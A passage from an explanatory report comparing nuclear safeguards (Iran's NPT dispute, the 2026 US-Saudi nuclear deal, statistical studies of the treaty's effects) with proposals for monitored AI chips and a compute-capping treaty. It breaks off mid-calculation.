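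After the 2025 attacks, Iranian legislators called for leaving the NPT, and parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. The government stayed in the treaty, and in November 2026 it reaffirmed its "firm commitment" to resume full safeguards once legal and practical conditions allowed. As a member, Iran can keep invoking its treaty rights while inspectors see very little. Leaving would end its legal duty to let them back in, but many governments would see it as a decision to build a bomb.

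### Whether Iran lost its protection or never had any

Iran's account begins with the American withdrawal. Iran had accepted exceptional inspection and kept the limits, but it lost most of the promised trade anyway. Israel, which has never joined the NPT, and the United States, one of the treaty's sponsors, then bombed Iran while the Agency still had inspectors in the country. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster, reports that Iran's envoy to the Agency, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible for the break in monitoring would reverse cause and effect.

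Western governments base their case on Iran's record of concealment. Iran hid material, ended the Protocol's visits and built up a stock of uranium for which it had no convincing civilian use. They argue that a state that breaks its safeguards agreement cannot expect the confidence that safeguards are supposed to provide. At the IAEA's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

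Iran's breaches explain why it had few defenders in the West and why UN sanctions returned in September 2025, but they do not by themselves justify the bombing. If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the board can report it to the Security Council. Nothing in that agreement or the NPT allows another country to destroy the state's nuclear plants. Israel said it was acting against an imminent threat, but Grossi said at the time that the Agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

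Iran's account also has a weakness. No air force attacked Iranian nuclear plants between 2016 and early 2021, when inspection was at its fullest. Inspection may have given some protection, though Iran also had much less to bomb then. Inspectors also did not lead the attackers to Natanz and Fordow, since Western intelligence agencies knew of both sites before Iran declared them.

Another government could reasonably conclude that inspection protects a country only from opponents who are willing to be reassured. It might also worry that the promised benefits would not last. Iran had put its centrifuges into storage and admitted the inspectors in return for sanctions relief, which a new American president could reverse on his own.

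### What the United States agreed with Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia wants two large power reactors and has said it intends to develop the whole fuel cycle, including enrichment. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS in 2018 that Saudi Arabia did not want nuclear weapons but would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran got the bomb.

Saudi Arabia was slow to accept even ordinary inspections. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* dates the country's comprehensive safeguards agreement to 2009, but a small quantities protocol suspended most inspections until 2024.

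Earlier American administrations asked Saudi Arabia to sign the Additional Protocol and give up enrichment and reprocessing. The Trump administration dropped both demands. The two energy ministers signed a 123 agreement in July 2026, and the administration sent it to Congress on 24 August. The Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the deal, has analysed the text in detail. Enrichment would go ahead in stages:

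1. When the agreement takes effect, the two governments begin a two-year study of enrichment and of conversion, the step that turns uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. They must consider the risk of proliferation as well as the commercial case.
2. After the study, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement if both governments consent in writing. The limit is 5 percent.
3. To go above 5 percent, up to 20, they must complete a second study and agree again.

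The United States could also consider transferring enrichment technology, which it has never supplied to a non-nuclear-weapon state. It would not hand over restricted data such as centrifuge designs. Press reports describe a "black box" plant that Americans would build and run in Saudi Arabia without letting Saudi staff see how the machines work.

The consent rule covers uranium that the United States supplies and uranium produced with American equipment, so it may not stop Saudi Arabia from enriching other uranium with other equipment. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that if the study comes out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia will be free to pursue it alone or with another country after ten years. Two classified side letters to the agreement may contain this term.

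### Inspection by project

Instead of the Protocol, the two countries signed a bilateral safeguards agreement for the IAEA to carry out. The IAEA's board must approve it before any cooperation begins. The agreement includes several of the Protocol's tools but applies them only at "covered sites", where the two countries work together.

| | Additional Protocol | US-Saudi bilateral safeguards agreement |
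|---|---|---|
| Reach | The whole country | Covered sites |
| Notice of a visit | 24 hours, or two if inspectors are already on the site | The same |
| Ten-year fuel-cycle plans | Yes | Yes |
| Uranium mines and mills | Yes | Apparently not, if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |
| Centrifuge research without nuclear material | Yes | No |
| Environmental samples | At places inspectors visit, and over wide areas if the board approves | At covered sites |
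| Suspicion about an undeclared place | Inspectors can ask to go there | No clear right of access; the two governments consult the Agency |

Saudi Arabia's comprehensive agreement still applies to all its nuclear material, and the Agency can request a special inspection. But the additional access depends on where the American project is, much as item-specific safeguards in the 1960s depended on which reactor a country had bought. The Saudi terms would do little to expose a secret programme like Iraq's outside the covered sites.

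Grossi has nevertheless praised the planned inspection terms. In September he said that they came close to the Protocol (Geo News' *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers* (2026)), and on 18 November he called them "very satisfactory" (Murphy's *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections* (2026)). This makes sense if the alternative was a Saudi programme with no additional inspection. He could not demand the Protocol, because signing it is voluntary. His approval is weaker evidence that inspectors would detect a hidden plant, since the terms give them no clear right to look for one.

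### The argument over the Saudi deal

The US government's case for the deal is partly commercial. The US Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises a "decades-long, multi-billion-dollar partnership". Supporters add that if Americans stay away, Russia or China will help the Saudis on looser terms. Saudi Arabia has already sought bids for its first reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies.

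The argument is convincing for reactors, since Egypt bought them from Russia without signing the Protocol, but less convincing for enrichment. The Arms Control Association points out that neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, and both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Saudi Arabia does not meet the group's 2011 conditions for buying it, because it has neither the Protocol nor a regional inspection arrangement. The conditions are not binding, but the United States had pushed for them.

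Richard Nephew, a former American official who worked on the 2015 Iran deal, gives a more careful defence of the Saudi deal, which he found better than earlier leaks had led him to expect. In *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, Nephew (2026) welcomes that the study includes conversion, because a country that makes its own feed gas in bulk could divert some to a secret plant. He also argues that the American role in choosing sites and suppliers amounts to a veto over Saudi projects. He is still concerned about the risk of cheating and the precedent.

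Nephew thinks the 5 percent enrichment limit would keep Saudi Arabia a reasonable distance from weapon-grade uranium. That distance is shorter than it looks, because enriching uranium to 5 percent takes well over half of the separation work needed to reach weapon grade. Iran had to accept a lower limit of 3.67 percent. The Saudi limit would also do little against a plant that inspectors did not know about.

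The veto may also be weaker than it looks. The agreement commits Saudi Arabia to using "qualified suppliers", but these can include any company both governments approve. In a November 2026 brief, the Arms Control Association cites reports that a side letter lets Saudi Arabia turn to foreign companies if they offer more competitive terms. It also asks how the United States would keep control of a black-box plant if Saudi Arabia nationalised it.

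Opponents in Congress come from both parties. Senators John Barrasso, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, warned about the effect on Iran. Marco Rubio, who as secretary of state recommended the agreement to the president, once co-wrote a Senate bill to require the Protocol and a ban on Saudi enrichment. His co-author, Edward Markey, is now trying to block the agreement.

### A vote in December, and conditions after signature

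The agreement takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. The president could veto the resolution, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override him. On 1 December 2026 Markey and Jeff Merkley, the resolution's Democratic sponsors, expected a Senate vote within days. Markey called the pact "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race". *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (Zengerle, 2026) reported that the resolution was unlikely to pass.

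The Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) expected the agreement to come into force later in December. But the Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and could make the agreement difficult to carry out. Congress once attached conditions to export licences under the nuclear agreement with China, and it could do the same here.

On 23 July, a day after the Saudi minister signed, Trump posted that the deal was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several countries have recognised Israel. The agreement does not mention the accords, but White House officials say the condition stands, and Saudi officials have avoided arguing about it. Saudi Arabia negotiated much better terms than earlier buyers did, but like them, it risks Washington changing its mind after signing.

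### What the deal tells states that accepted more

The United Arab Emirates signed the Protocol and renounced enrichment in its 123 agreement. Saudi Arabia refused to do either and may get American help to enrich. The Saudi deal would give the UAE strong grounds to ask for matching terms under its own agreement, though Washington would not have to grant them.

Saudi Arabia lost time by holding out. It approved its nuclear plan in 2017 and was still considering bids in 2026, while the UAE had four working reactors by 2024. Its refusal gained it only a study and a chance of American consent to enrichment, not a right to enrich. South Korea has had a similar chance since 2015, under an agreement that allows enrichment below 20 percent if a joint commission approves. The Saudi deal differs in that it may involve the transfer of American technology and does not require the Protocol.

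The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) warns that other states may now refuse the Protocol or seek enrichment on the same grounds. India had already obtained an exemption in 2008, but exporters could describe India as a unique case because it had nuclear weapons and would never join the treaty. Saudi Arabia is an ordinary non-nuclear-weapon state, so if the United States makes an exception for it, Egypt or Jordan can ask why they should accept stricter terms.

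The Arms Control Association thinks Iran will not agree to halt enrichment and restore the Protocol unless Saudi Arabia has to meet similar standards. Iran's record of concealment is a good reason to inspect it more heavily, but its negotiators would be making concessions to reassure Saudi Arabia, which has openly threatened to match any Iranian bomb and has accepted less inspection itself.

### What the non-aligned states want

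Iran, Saudi Arabia and the UAE all belong to the Non-Aligned Movement. The movement restated its position in papers for the 2025 preparatory meeting of the NPT and in a statement of 4 May 2026, during the review conference. It makes three main demands:

- Governments should treat the comprehensive safeguards agreement as the standard for inspection and the Additional Protocol as a voluntary extra.
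- Exporters should stop adding conditions to nuclear trade beyond those in the treaty, because such conditions breach it.
- The nuclear-weapon states should accept full safeguards themselves.

The movement is right that the Protocol is voluntary, and the Saudi deal shows that even the Protocol's leading advocate will settle for an alternative. But a state's legal duty doesn't determine how much inspection is needed to find a secret plant.

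The claim that additional trade conditions breach the treaty is harder to defend. The treaty forbids exports without safeguards, but it does not say exporters can ask for nothing more. The movement has a better case on unequal treatment. Exporters have defended the Protocol as a necessary precaution when selling enrichment technology, and that will be harder to argue if the United States waives it for a government that has talked publicly about acquiring the bomb.

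Full safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states would be expensive and would not prevent any weapons, but they would subject American, Russian and Chinese companies to the same inspections as their competitors. West Germany and Japan wanted much the same thing in the 1960s and got only voluntary offers.

The movement has also long called for a binding ban on attacks against peaceful nuclear plants. Such a ban would address Iran's complaint more directly than any change to inspections, though governments would still argue over which plants were peaceful.

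### Three review conferences without an agreement

A single government can block a review conference's final document. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected the draft. It would have required a conference by March 2016 on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, even if Israel had not agreed to the terms.

In August 2022 only Russia objected to the draft final document of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference. The draft expressed concern about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine, which Russian troops had occupied that March. Ukraine had all its nuclear material under safeguards, and in the 1990s it had given up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. The Russian invasion broke those assurances, and Russia could then veto the members' joint statement about the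 power station.

The 2026 conference opened in New York on 27 April, two months after the second attack on Iran began, and became the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Iran and the United States each had a veto, so the members could not adopt any account of the bombing, or of Iran's duty to readmit inspectors, that either rejected. Older disputes over disarmament and the Protocol were also unresolved. Some states wanted the conference to condemn attacks on safeguarded plants, and some wanted it to call on Iran to let the inspectors back in, but it agreed on neither statement.

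## What statistical studies found about access, security and cost

At review conferences, diplomats argue about whether non-nuclear-weapon states received what the treaty promised them. Political scientists have tried to test parts of that argument by counting trade agreements, aid payments and weapons programmes across many countries. Their evidence is fairly good on who received aid, but much weaker on whether the treaty kept any country from building a bomb. Evidence on what inspections cost the inspected country is fragmentary.

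### Suppliers favoured their friends

Non-nuclear states hoped that Article IV would make it easier for treaty members than for other countries to find suppliers. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that suppliers tended to help their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies tended to help other democracies. It found very little support for the idea that suppliers were rewarding good behaviour on non-proliferation. The later American deals with India and Saudi Arabia fit that pattern.

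Agreements are a rough measure of trade, though, because some lead to a power station and others to a few exchange visits or nothing. Fuhrmann's result also mostly describes years when suppliers had no common rule favouring treaty members. More than a third of the period came before the treaty opened for signature, and most of the rest came before exporters first gave members an advantage in 1992.

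### The Additional Protocol brought some countries a little more aid

The IAEA also gives aid directly. Its technical cooperation programme pays for training, expert advice and equipment, much of it for medicine, farming and water management. Getmansky's *Who Gets What from IOs* examines who received this aid from 2004 to 2012, using 1,313 yearly observations of 157 IAEA members. One set of models estimated whether a country received any aid in a given year, and another estimated how much. Getmansky also scored each country from 0 to 1 on how differently it voted from the United States at the UN.

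Having an Additional Protocol in force made no clear difference to aid on average, but it did help countries whose votes were far from Washington's. Among countries at about 0.95 on the scale, those with a Protocol in force were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to receive aid than similar countries without one. A country like Cuba, at about 0.9, received an estimated 27 percent more aid once it joined, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 60 percent.

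The average allocation was about $403,000 a year, so 27 percent is roughly $109,000, too little to persuade Egypt to drop its demands over Israel.

The finding that close friends of the United States apparently did worse after joining the Protocol is probably misleading. Rich allies seldom apply for aid, and the public data show only who received it, not who applied and was turned down. Getmansky thinks this gap in the data distorts the results for friends of the United States much more than for countries that disagree with it.

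The United Arab Emirates appears to have been rewarded for signing the Protocol in 2009, but it was also starting a nuclear power programme, so it had more reason to ask for help. It received under $100,000 a year before signing, $455,700 in 2009, and between about $397,000 and $707,000 a year afterwards. Qatar, which did not join, averaged about $160,000 and saw no comparable jump.

Influence inside the IAEA seems to have been worth more to countries than accepting extra inspection. Some countries hold seats on its board because they are the most advanced in their region. Getmansky estimates that such a seat brought a country like South Africa 77 percent more aid than a similar country without one received. The estimate ranges from 21 to 159 percent.

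All these sums are small compared with the cost of reactors. National projects for all recipients cost about $499 million in total over the nine years, in 2009 dollars, while the UAE's contract for four reactors was worth about $20 billion. The aid was also available to countries outside the NPT. Getmansky cites a 2009 GAO report suggesting that countries barred from direct American nuclear aid, because they were outside the treaty or had links to terrorism, often received help through the IAEA.

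### Whether civil technology spread weapons

Exporters justified their restrictions after 1974 by saying that civil nuclear technology helps countries build bombs. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig tested this claim for the most dangerous transfers, such as enrichment and reprocessing plants, and found that they were important in determining which countries acquired weapons.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann found that even training scientists or supplying research and power reactors made a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them. If that is right, exporters had reason to worry about almost everything they sold, including the civilian assistance that Article IV most clearly encourages.

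A government that already wants a bomb has more reason to ask for reactors and training, so the wish for a bomb may come before the aid. The same problem applies to IAEA aid. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reported in 2014 that countries with weapons programmes made more use of the Agency's technical cooperation. Getmansky also found that such countries were more likely to receive aid, though not in larger amounts. These countries included China, India and Pakistan, which already had nuclear weapons, so the link does not show that the aid led any country to start a programme.

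Hymans (2011) doubts that civil nuclear assistance reliably makes a developing country better at building weapons, and argues that it may often hinder weapons development. Hymans relies on the history of Tito's Yugoslavia, which shows that assistance can backfire but not how often it does.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme adds to a country's technical ability to build weapons, but argues that political effects tend to cancel this out. Foreign governments are more likely to notice a weapons effort in a country with an energy programme, and can threaten to cut off its fuel and equipment. Miller calls the old fear that reactors would spread bombs partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because policymakers who believed it acted to prevent that spread.

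Fuhrmann and Miller can both be partly right, since a country that buys reactors gains skills and also has more to lose. Their disagreement matters most for ordinary reactors, because the case for restricting them is weaker than the case for restricting enrichment and reprocessing. If Miller is right that outside pressure helped keep energy programmes peaceful, the programmes' good record does not justify removing that pressure.

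### Whether the treaty reduced weapons programmes

For many states, the main gain from the NPT was confidence that their neighbours would not build a bomb. Researchers can easily count weapons programmes among members and non-members, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference, if any, the treaty caused.

Countries choose whether to join, and those that never wanted a bomb have the least reason to refuse. Suppose that 10 countries out of 100 want nuclear weapons and will pursue them whatever they sign, so the treaty has no effect at all:

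| | Join the treaty | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Want a bomb | 2 | 8 |
| Do not want one | 88 | 2 |
| Share pursuing a bomb | 2 of 90, about 2% | 8 of 10, or 80% |

Members look far more peaceful than non-members, although the treaty has changed nobody's behaviour. In general,

N − M = (M₀ − M) + (N − M₀)

where N is the share of non-members pursuing a bomb, M is the share of members doing so, and M₀ is the share of those same members that would have done so if they had stayed out. The first bracket is the treaty's effect on its members. The second is the difference that would have existed anyway. In the example, M₀ equals M, so the whole gap of 78 percentage points comes from the second bracket. In real life nobody can observe M₀.

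A simple comparison of members and non-members can also understate the treaty's effect. If powerful countries push the governments they most suspect of wanting a bomb into joining, the members will include some that still want one.

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains why the treaty's effect is hard to measure and reviews 13 quantitative studies. Six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Governments hide when their weapons programmes start and stop, and few programmes have succeeded, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's conclusion.

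Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt, in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in each year, from what else they knew about it, then compared members with non-members that looked very similar. According to CSIS, they put the chance of a country pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

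If this is close to the truth, the treaty greatly benefited the neighbors of potential nuclear powers. But matching can only account for differences that researchers can observe. Two governments may look alike in the data while one secretly wants a bomb and has strong reasons to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge this, but they calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS considers their study the most credible statistical answer so far, but suspects that the question may have no definite answer.

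The effect of threats is also hard to see in the data, because leaders who expect sanctions may never start a weapons programme, and the threat is then never carried out. In a discussion published by the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, reviewers praised Nicholas Miller for taking this into account in his book on American sanctions. Comparing treaty members with outsiders also misses any effect American pressure had on both groups.

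The protection a country gets from the treaty may also depend on how other members behave. Kaplow (2014) argues that where states rely on each other to keep their promises, a poor record of compliance should lead to more violations later, even if the rules stay the same. The paper tested this on violations of the nuclear non-proliferation regime and found strong support. But researchers can count only the violations that came to light, so a bad year in the record may mean that more states cheated or that inspectors got better at catching them.

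### Why states joined

Political scientists also disagree about why so many countries signed the treaty. The answer affects how much of its success one can credit to offering technology in exchange for inspection.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman combine two familiar views of the treaty, as a bargain that most members wanted and as a cartel run by the nuclear powers. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), they build a game-theoretic model with roughly the following logic:

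1. Some states will give up nuclear weapons only if someone forces them to.
2. Forcing them is expensive, and a superpower that restrains its own allies risks being exploited if its rival does not do the same. The two therefore have to cooperate.
3. Even together they can afford to coerce only a few states, so the rest must comply willingly in return for the benefits of the bargain.

Most members may therefore have freely accepted a deal that would have collapsed without pressure on a minority. Coe and Vaynman tested the theory against how the superpowers reacted when states stayed out of the treaty or broke its terms, and found support for its predictions. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation.

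Historians who reviewed Coe and Vaynman's work in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017) generally admired it. Leopoldo Nuti had the most reservations. Coe and Vaynman trace the superpowers' cooperation largely to trouble with their own allies, especially France and China. Nuti gave more weight to Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany, and to the point when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted a stable Europe. On this view, they cooperated on non-proliferation only when it suited their wider Cold War aims.

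In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues that the United States was central to getting countries to join agreements such as the NPT. Countries already closely tied to the American-led order joined with little urging. American officials pressed others through diplomacy, rewards and sometimes coercion. For example, after India's 1974 nuclear test, the United States and Canada threatened to withhold nuclear technology and materials from countries that had not ratified the NPT.

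Gibbons's account does not easily explain why several of the Soviet Union's allies signed the treaty on the first day, since they were hardly responding to American leadership. Coe and Vaynman explain this more easily. Gibbons's account is a better fit for the Additional Protocol, which governments negotiated after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Getmansky's findings on aid are also consistent with Gibbons's account, because the extra money went to countries that disagreed with Washington and might have needed persuading. Getmansky cites a similar argument by Daniel Verdier (2008) that states with no interest in the bomb received only the treaty's general benefits, while those that stood to lose by complying were also offered individual rewards.

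If Verdier is right, a country that joined willingly got less than one that bargained. Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia would not be surprised.

A chapter of Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) examines the decision to join the NPT from the joining state's side, using archival documents on Australia and Switzerland and a statistical test on NPT membership. Both countries had considered building nuclear weapons before they joined, so signing required them to give something up. Case studies like these are probably the best way to find out what a government wanted before it signed, because membership data don't include that information.

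Buyers also do better when sellers compete for them. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) describes a market of suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", powers that try to stop dangerous sales. Without a cartel, more suppliers enter and compete harder, which makes it easier to obtain the means to build a bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union blocked this route, but Gheorghe warned that the conditions that allowed this might be eroding.

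The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a January 2026 policy brief, similarly argues that growing competition between the United States, Russia and China is eroding the cooperation on which non-proliferation has depended. The brief gives a reason for caution about the older results, though it does not re-estimate the treaty's effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu published in 2016, two years before the United States left the Iran deal and nine years before it bombed Iranian plants under safeguards. Their estimate of the effect of membership in earlier decades may be too high or too low for a government deciding today.

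### What inspection costs, and who pays

Safeguards are cheap for the world as a whole. Ward's *A Game Theoretic Approach to Safeguards Selection and Optimization* puts the IAEA's verification budget at about $145 million in 2007 and $160 million in 2010, an increase only slightly above inflation, while the Agency's workload kept growing. Adjusted for US inflation, the 2010 figure is about four times what the Agency spent on safeguards in 1978.

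Rich countries pay most of the cost. Members' contributions to the regular budget, which covers safeguards, roughly follow the UN's scale of assessments, with the relief for poorer countries agreed in 1971. The voluntary fund for technical cooperation uses a similar scale. According to Getmansky, the United States provided 25 percent of the fund from 2004 to 2012, Japan 16 percent and Germany 8 percent. Japan and Germany, which had to open their own industries to inspectors, therefore together paid almost as much towards aid for other countries as the United States did.

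An inspected country's own costs are harder to find because they are spread across ministries and power companies. Canada's inspection figures allow a rough estimate of one part, the staff time spent accompanying inspectors. If one employee accompanied each inspector all day, the 1,337 person-days of inspection in 2004 would have occupied about six full-time employees, and the 458 in 2014 about two. That is very little for a country with a large nuclear industry, but the estimate leaves out the people who keep the nuclear material accounts, the engineers who install cameras, any delay to the plant's normal work, and the years of effort that earned Canada the reduction in inspections.

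The feared loss of commercial secrets has not been quantified. No leaks from the Agency are known, but this is only partly reassuring because a company might never learn how a competitor got its design.

Giving up enrichment cost the UAE little, but it could cost a country much more if its fuel suppliers cut it off. A government cannot estimate that risk from past fuel prices, so it has to judge how its suppliers will behave over the roughly sixty years that a modern reactor can run.

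## 2022 to 2026: proposals and first deals for monitored AI chips

In October 2022 the United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China. A year later it tightened the rules and required licences for several dozen other countries, because buyers there could ship chips on to China. An export licence controls only the sale, so it does not show where a chip goes afterwards or what its owner does with it. Most proposals for monitored chips are meant to fill that gap.

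### Why governments control chips

Developers need data, algorithms and a great deal of computation to build an advanced AI model. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why chips are easier to regulate: large data centres use too much power to hide easily, exporters can refuse to sell chips, and anyone with access to the records can count the operations a set of chips has performed. Very few companies can make the most advanced processors. TSMC of Taiwan dominates, followed by Samsung and Intel, and all of them depend on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

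The comparison with uranium has limits. Chips give off no radiation for border guards to detect. A trained model is also just a file, so controls on chips do little once someone has copied it.

Exporters may not keep this control for long. Ansari estimates that chip manufacturing will stay concentrated until between 2032 and 2036. The most ambitious monitoring devices would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and about four more years to spread widely. If work had started in earnest in 2026, they would be widespread between about 2031 and 2034.

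### From sales records to inspectors

Ansari describes 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware and grades each by readiness. The grade "near-term" means engineers could build the mechanism without new science. The table groups the main mechanisms into five types, from least to most intrusive.

| Type | What it reveals | Who would receive the information | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and a chip registry | Who bought each chip and where it went | The exporting government or an international registry | Customs analysis is possible now; a registry is near-term |
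| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Whoever runs the checking servers, such as the chip's maker or an international body | Software is near-term; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
| Licences that expire | Whether the owner still has permission and, in some designs, how much the chip has been used | Whoever issues the licences | Needs research |
| Proof of computation | Whether a training run kept to the rules | A regulator or treaty body | Needs research |
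| Inspectors in data centres | How many chips there are, what the records show and possibly what is running | The inspecting body | Possible now |

A registry would number each chip and track it from factory to destruction, much as nuclear accountants track fuel. This would go further than the Additional Protocol's equipment reports, which do not track a machine after delivery. A registry would still depend on owners reporting honestly. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already hold more revealing records, because their bills show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Software can identify AI training from such data with 95 percent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work.

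Location checks rely on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question, which only that chip can answer, and times the reply:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip in Malaysia replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 kilometres of the server, closer than any part of the Chinese mainland. Because the owner can delay a reply but not speed it up, only a fast reply is good evidence of where the chip is. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough to cover the whole world, for under $1 million over several years. A cheater with the right equipment might still fool the system, and a chip that is switched off or disconnected sends no reply.

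A chip with an expiring licence needs a new signed permission from time to time. One design scatters 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, and each block disables part of the chip when its allowance runs out. At up to 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100 chip. Under a scheme described by RAND, an American research organisation, a chip without a valid licence would slow to 1 percent of its normal speed.

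The issuer need not learn much from such a licence, but could disable a chip by refusing to renew it. The IAEA has never been able to switch off a reactor. When the United States held up fuel for Tarapur, India had time to find another seller, whereas a chip would stop working when its licence ran out. Ansari thinks the main objection is political, because many states would not accept one country holding that power. Some designers would require the consent of several governments, but nobody has worked out the details.

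Proof of computation is the most technical type. During training, a developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used in between. A checker picks a few intervals, repeats the training from the saved copy at the start of each, and sees whether the result matches the next copy. Because the copies are valuable secrets, the two sides would do this on a small cluster of computers that both trust.

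The method can confirm a declared training run, but it cannot rule out other runs on the same chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest looking for a gap in the totals:

unexplained computation = total computation, estimated from power meters and other sensors − computation in declared runs

This is similar to the IAEA's "material unaccounted for" and has the same weakness at large sites. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 1 percent error equals the output of 1,000 chips. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise false alarms.

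Some chips can also sign a statement about the software they ran without revealing the data. Nvidia's H100 has this feature, but Nvidia designed it to protect cloud customers. It would be less reliable against a determined owner with physical access to the chip.

Monitoring could also extend to how people use finished models. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists 20 mechanisms for this, 12 of which have a counterpart among Ansari's hardware mechanisms. One of the 12 would trace individual requests to identified accounts. An importing government might find that harder to accept than a check on where its chips are, because it could expose what its companies and citizens ask an AI system to do.

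Inspectors could count chips, compare their numbers with a registry and examine the records of large training runs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also describes continuous monitoring, in which inspectors stay at a site to watch for tampering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that such access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues would add interviews with staff, protected channels for whistleblowers and national intelligence work. All three could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat.

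The types at the two ends of the table are therefore the most ready. In the next few years, a government that agreed to let others check what its chips compute would mostly have to let in human inspectors, because the devices that might replace them are unfinished.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but probably could after five years of serious effort. They consider agreements to share chips verifiable now, provided the exporter is willing to tolerate the remaining risk of misuse, a judgement that reactor suppliers also had to make.

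### A device that rivals could trust

ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a set of reports on a device called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. The device is a second processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip, that can record what the chip does or block what the rules forbid. Governments could update the rules later. The first report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), lists the device's limits, including that it would be hard to build and could govern only the most advanced AI.

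Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask why a country would trust such a device if a rival had designed it. Suspicion has some basis, since many people believe the US National Security Agency weakened an encryption standard on purpose. Countries could jointly review an existing design or make a new one, justifying each choice to the others. If they could not cooperate that closely, two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock itself whenever the two processors gave different results. This might raise the cost of the security parts from 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent. Aarne and Petrie think countries outside both blocs could also trust the device, unless the blocs colluded. A middle power would have to judge the risk of collusion without having its own component in the device.

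Inspectors would also watch the factories and take random samples of finished devices. If they examine a share p of all devices and someone has tampered with n of them, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Examining one device in 1,000 would give a 63 percent chance of noticing a batch of 1,000 bad devices and a 99 percent chance of noticing 5,000. A single bad device would almost certainly go unnoticed. That would not matter much for large-scale training, but Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

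Under the original plan, chips would enforce the rules automatically. Ansari says the plan's designers now think this is unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as violating their sovereignty.

### A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Several researchers have proposed treaties modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft. The most detailed on chips is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. The institute thinks AI much smarter than humans would probably kill everyone if built with current methods.

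Their draft treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover models that companies were already building.

The draft also requires monitoring for any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and a developer might use half of that in practice. For 16 of them,

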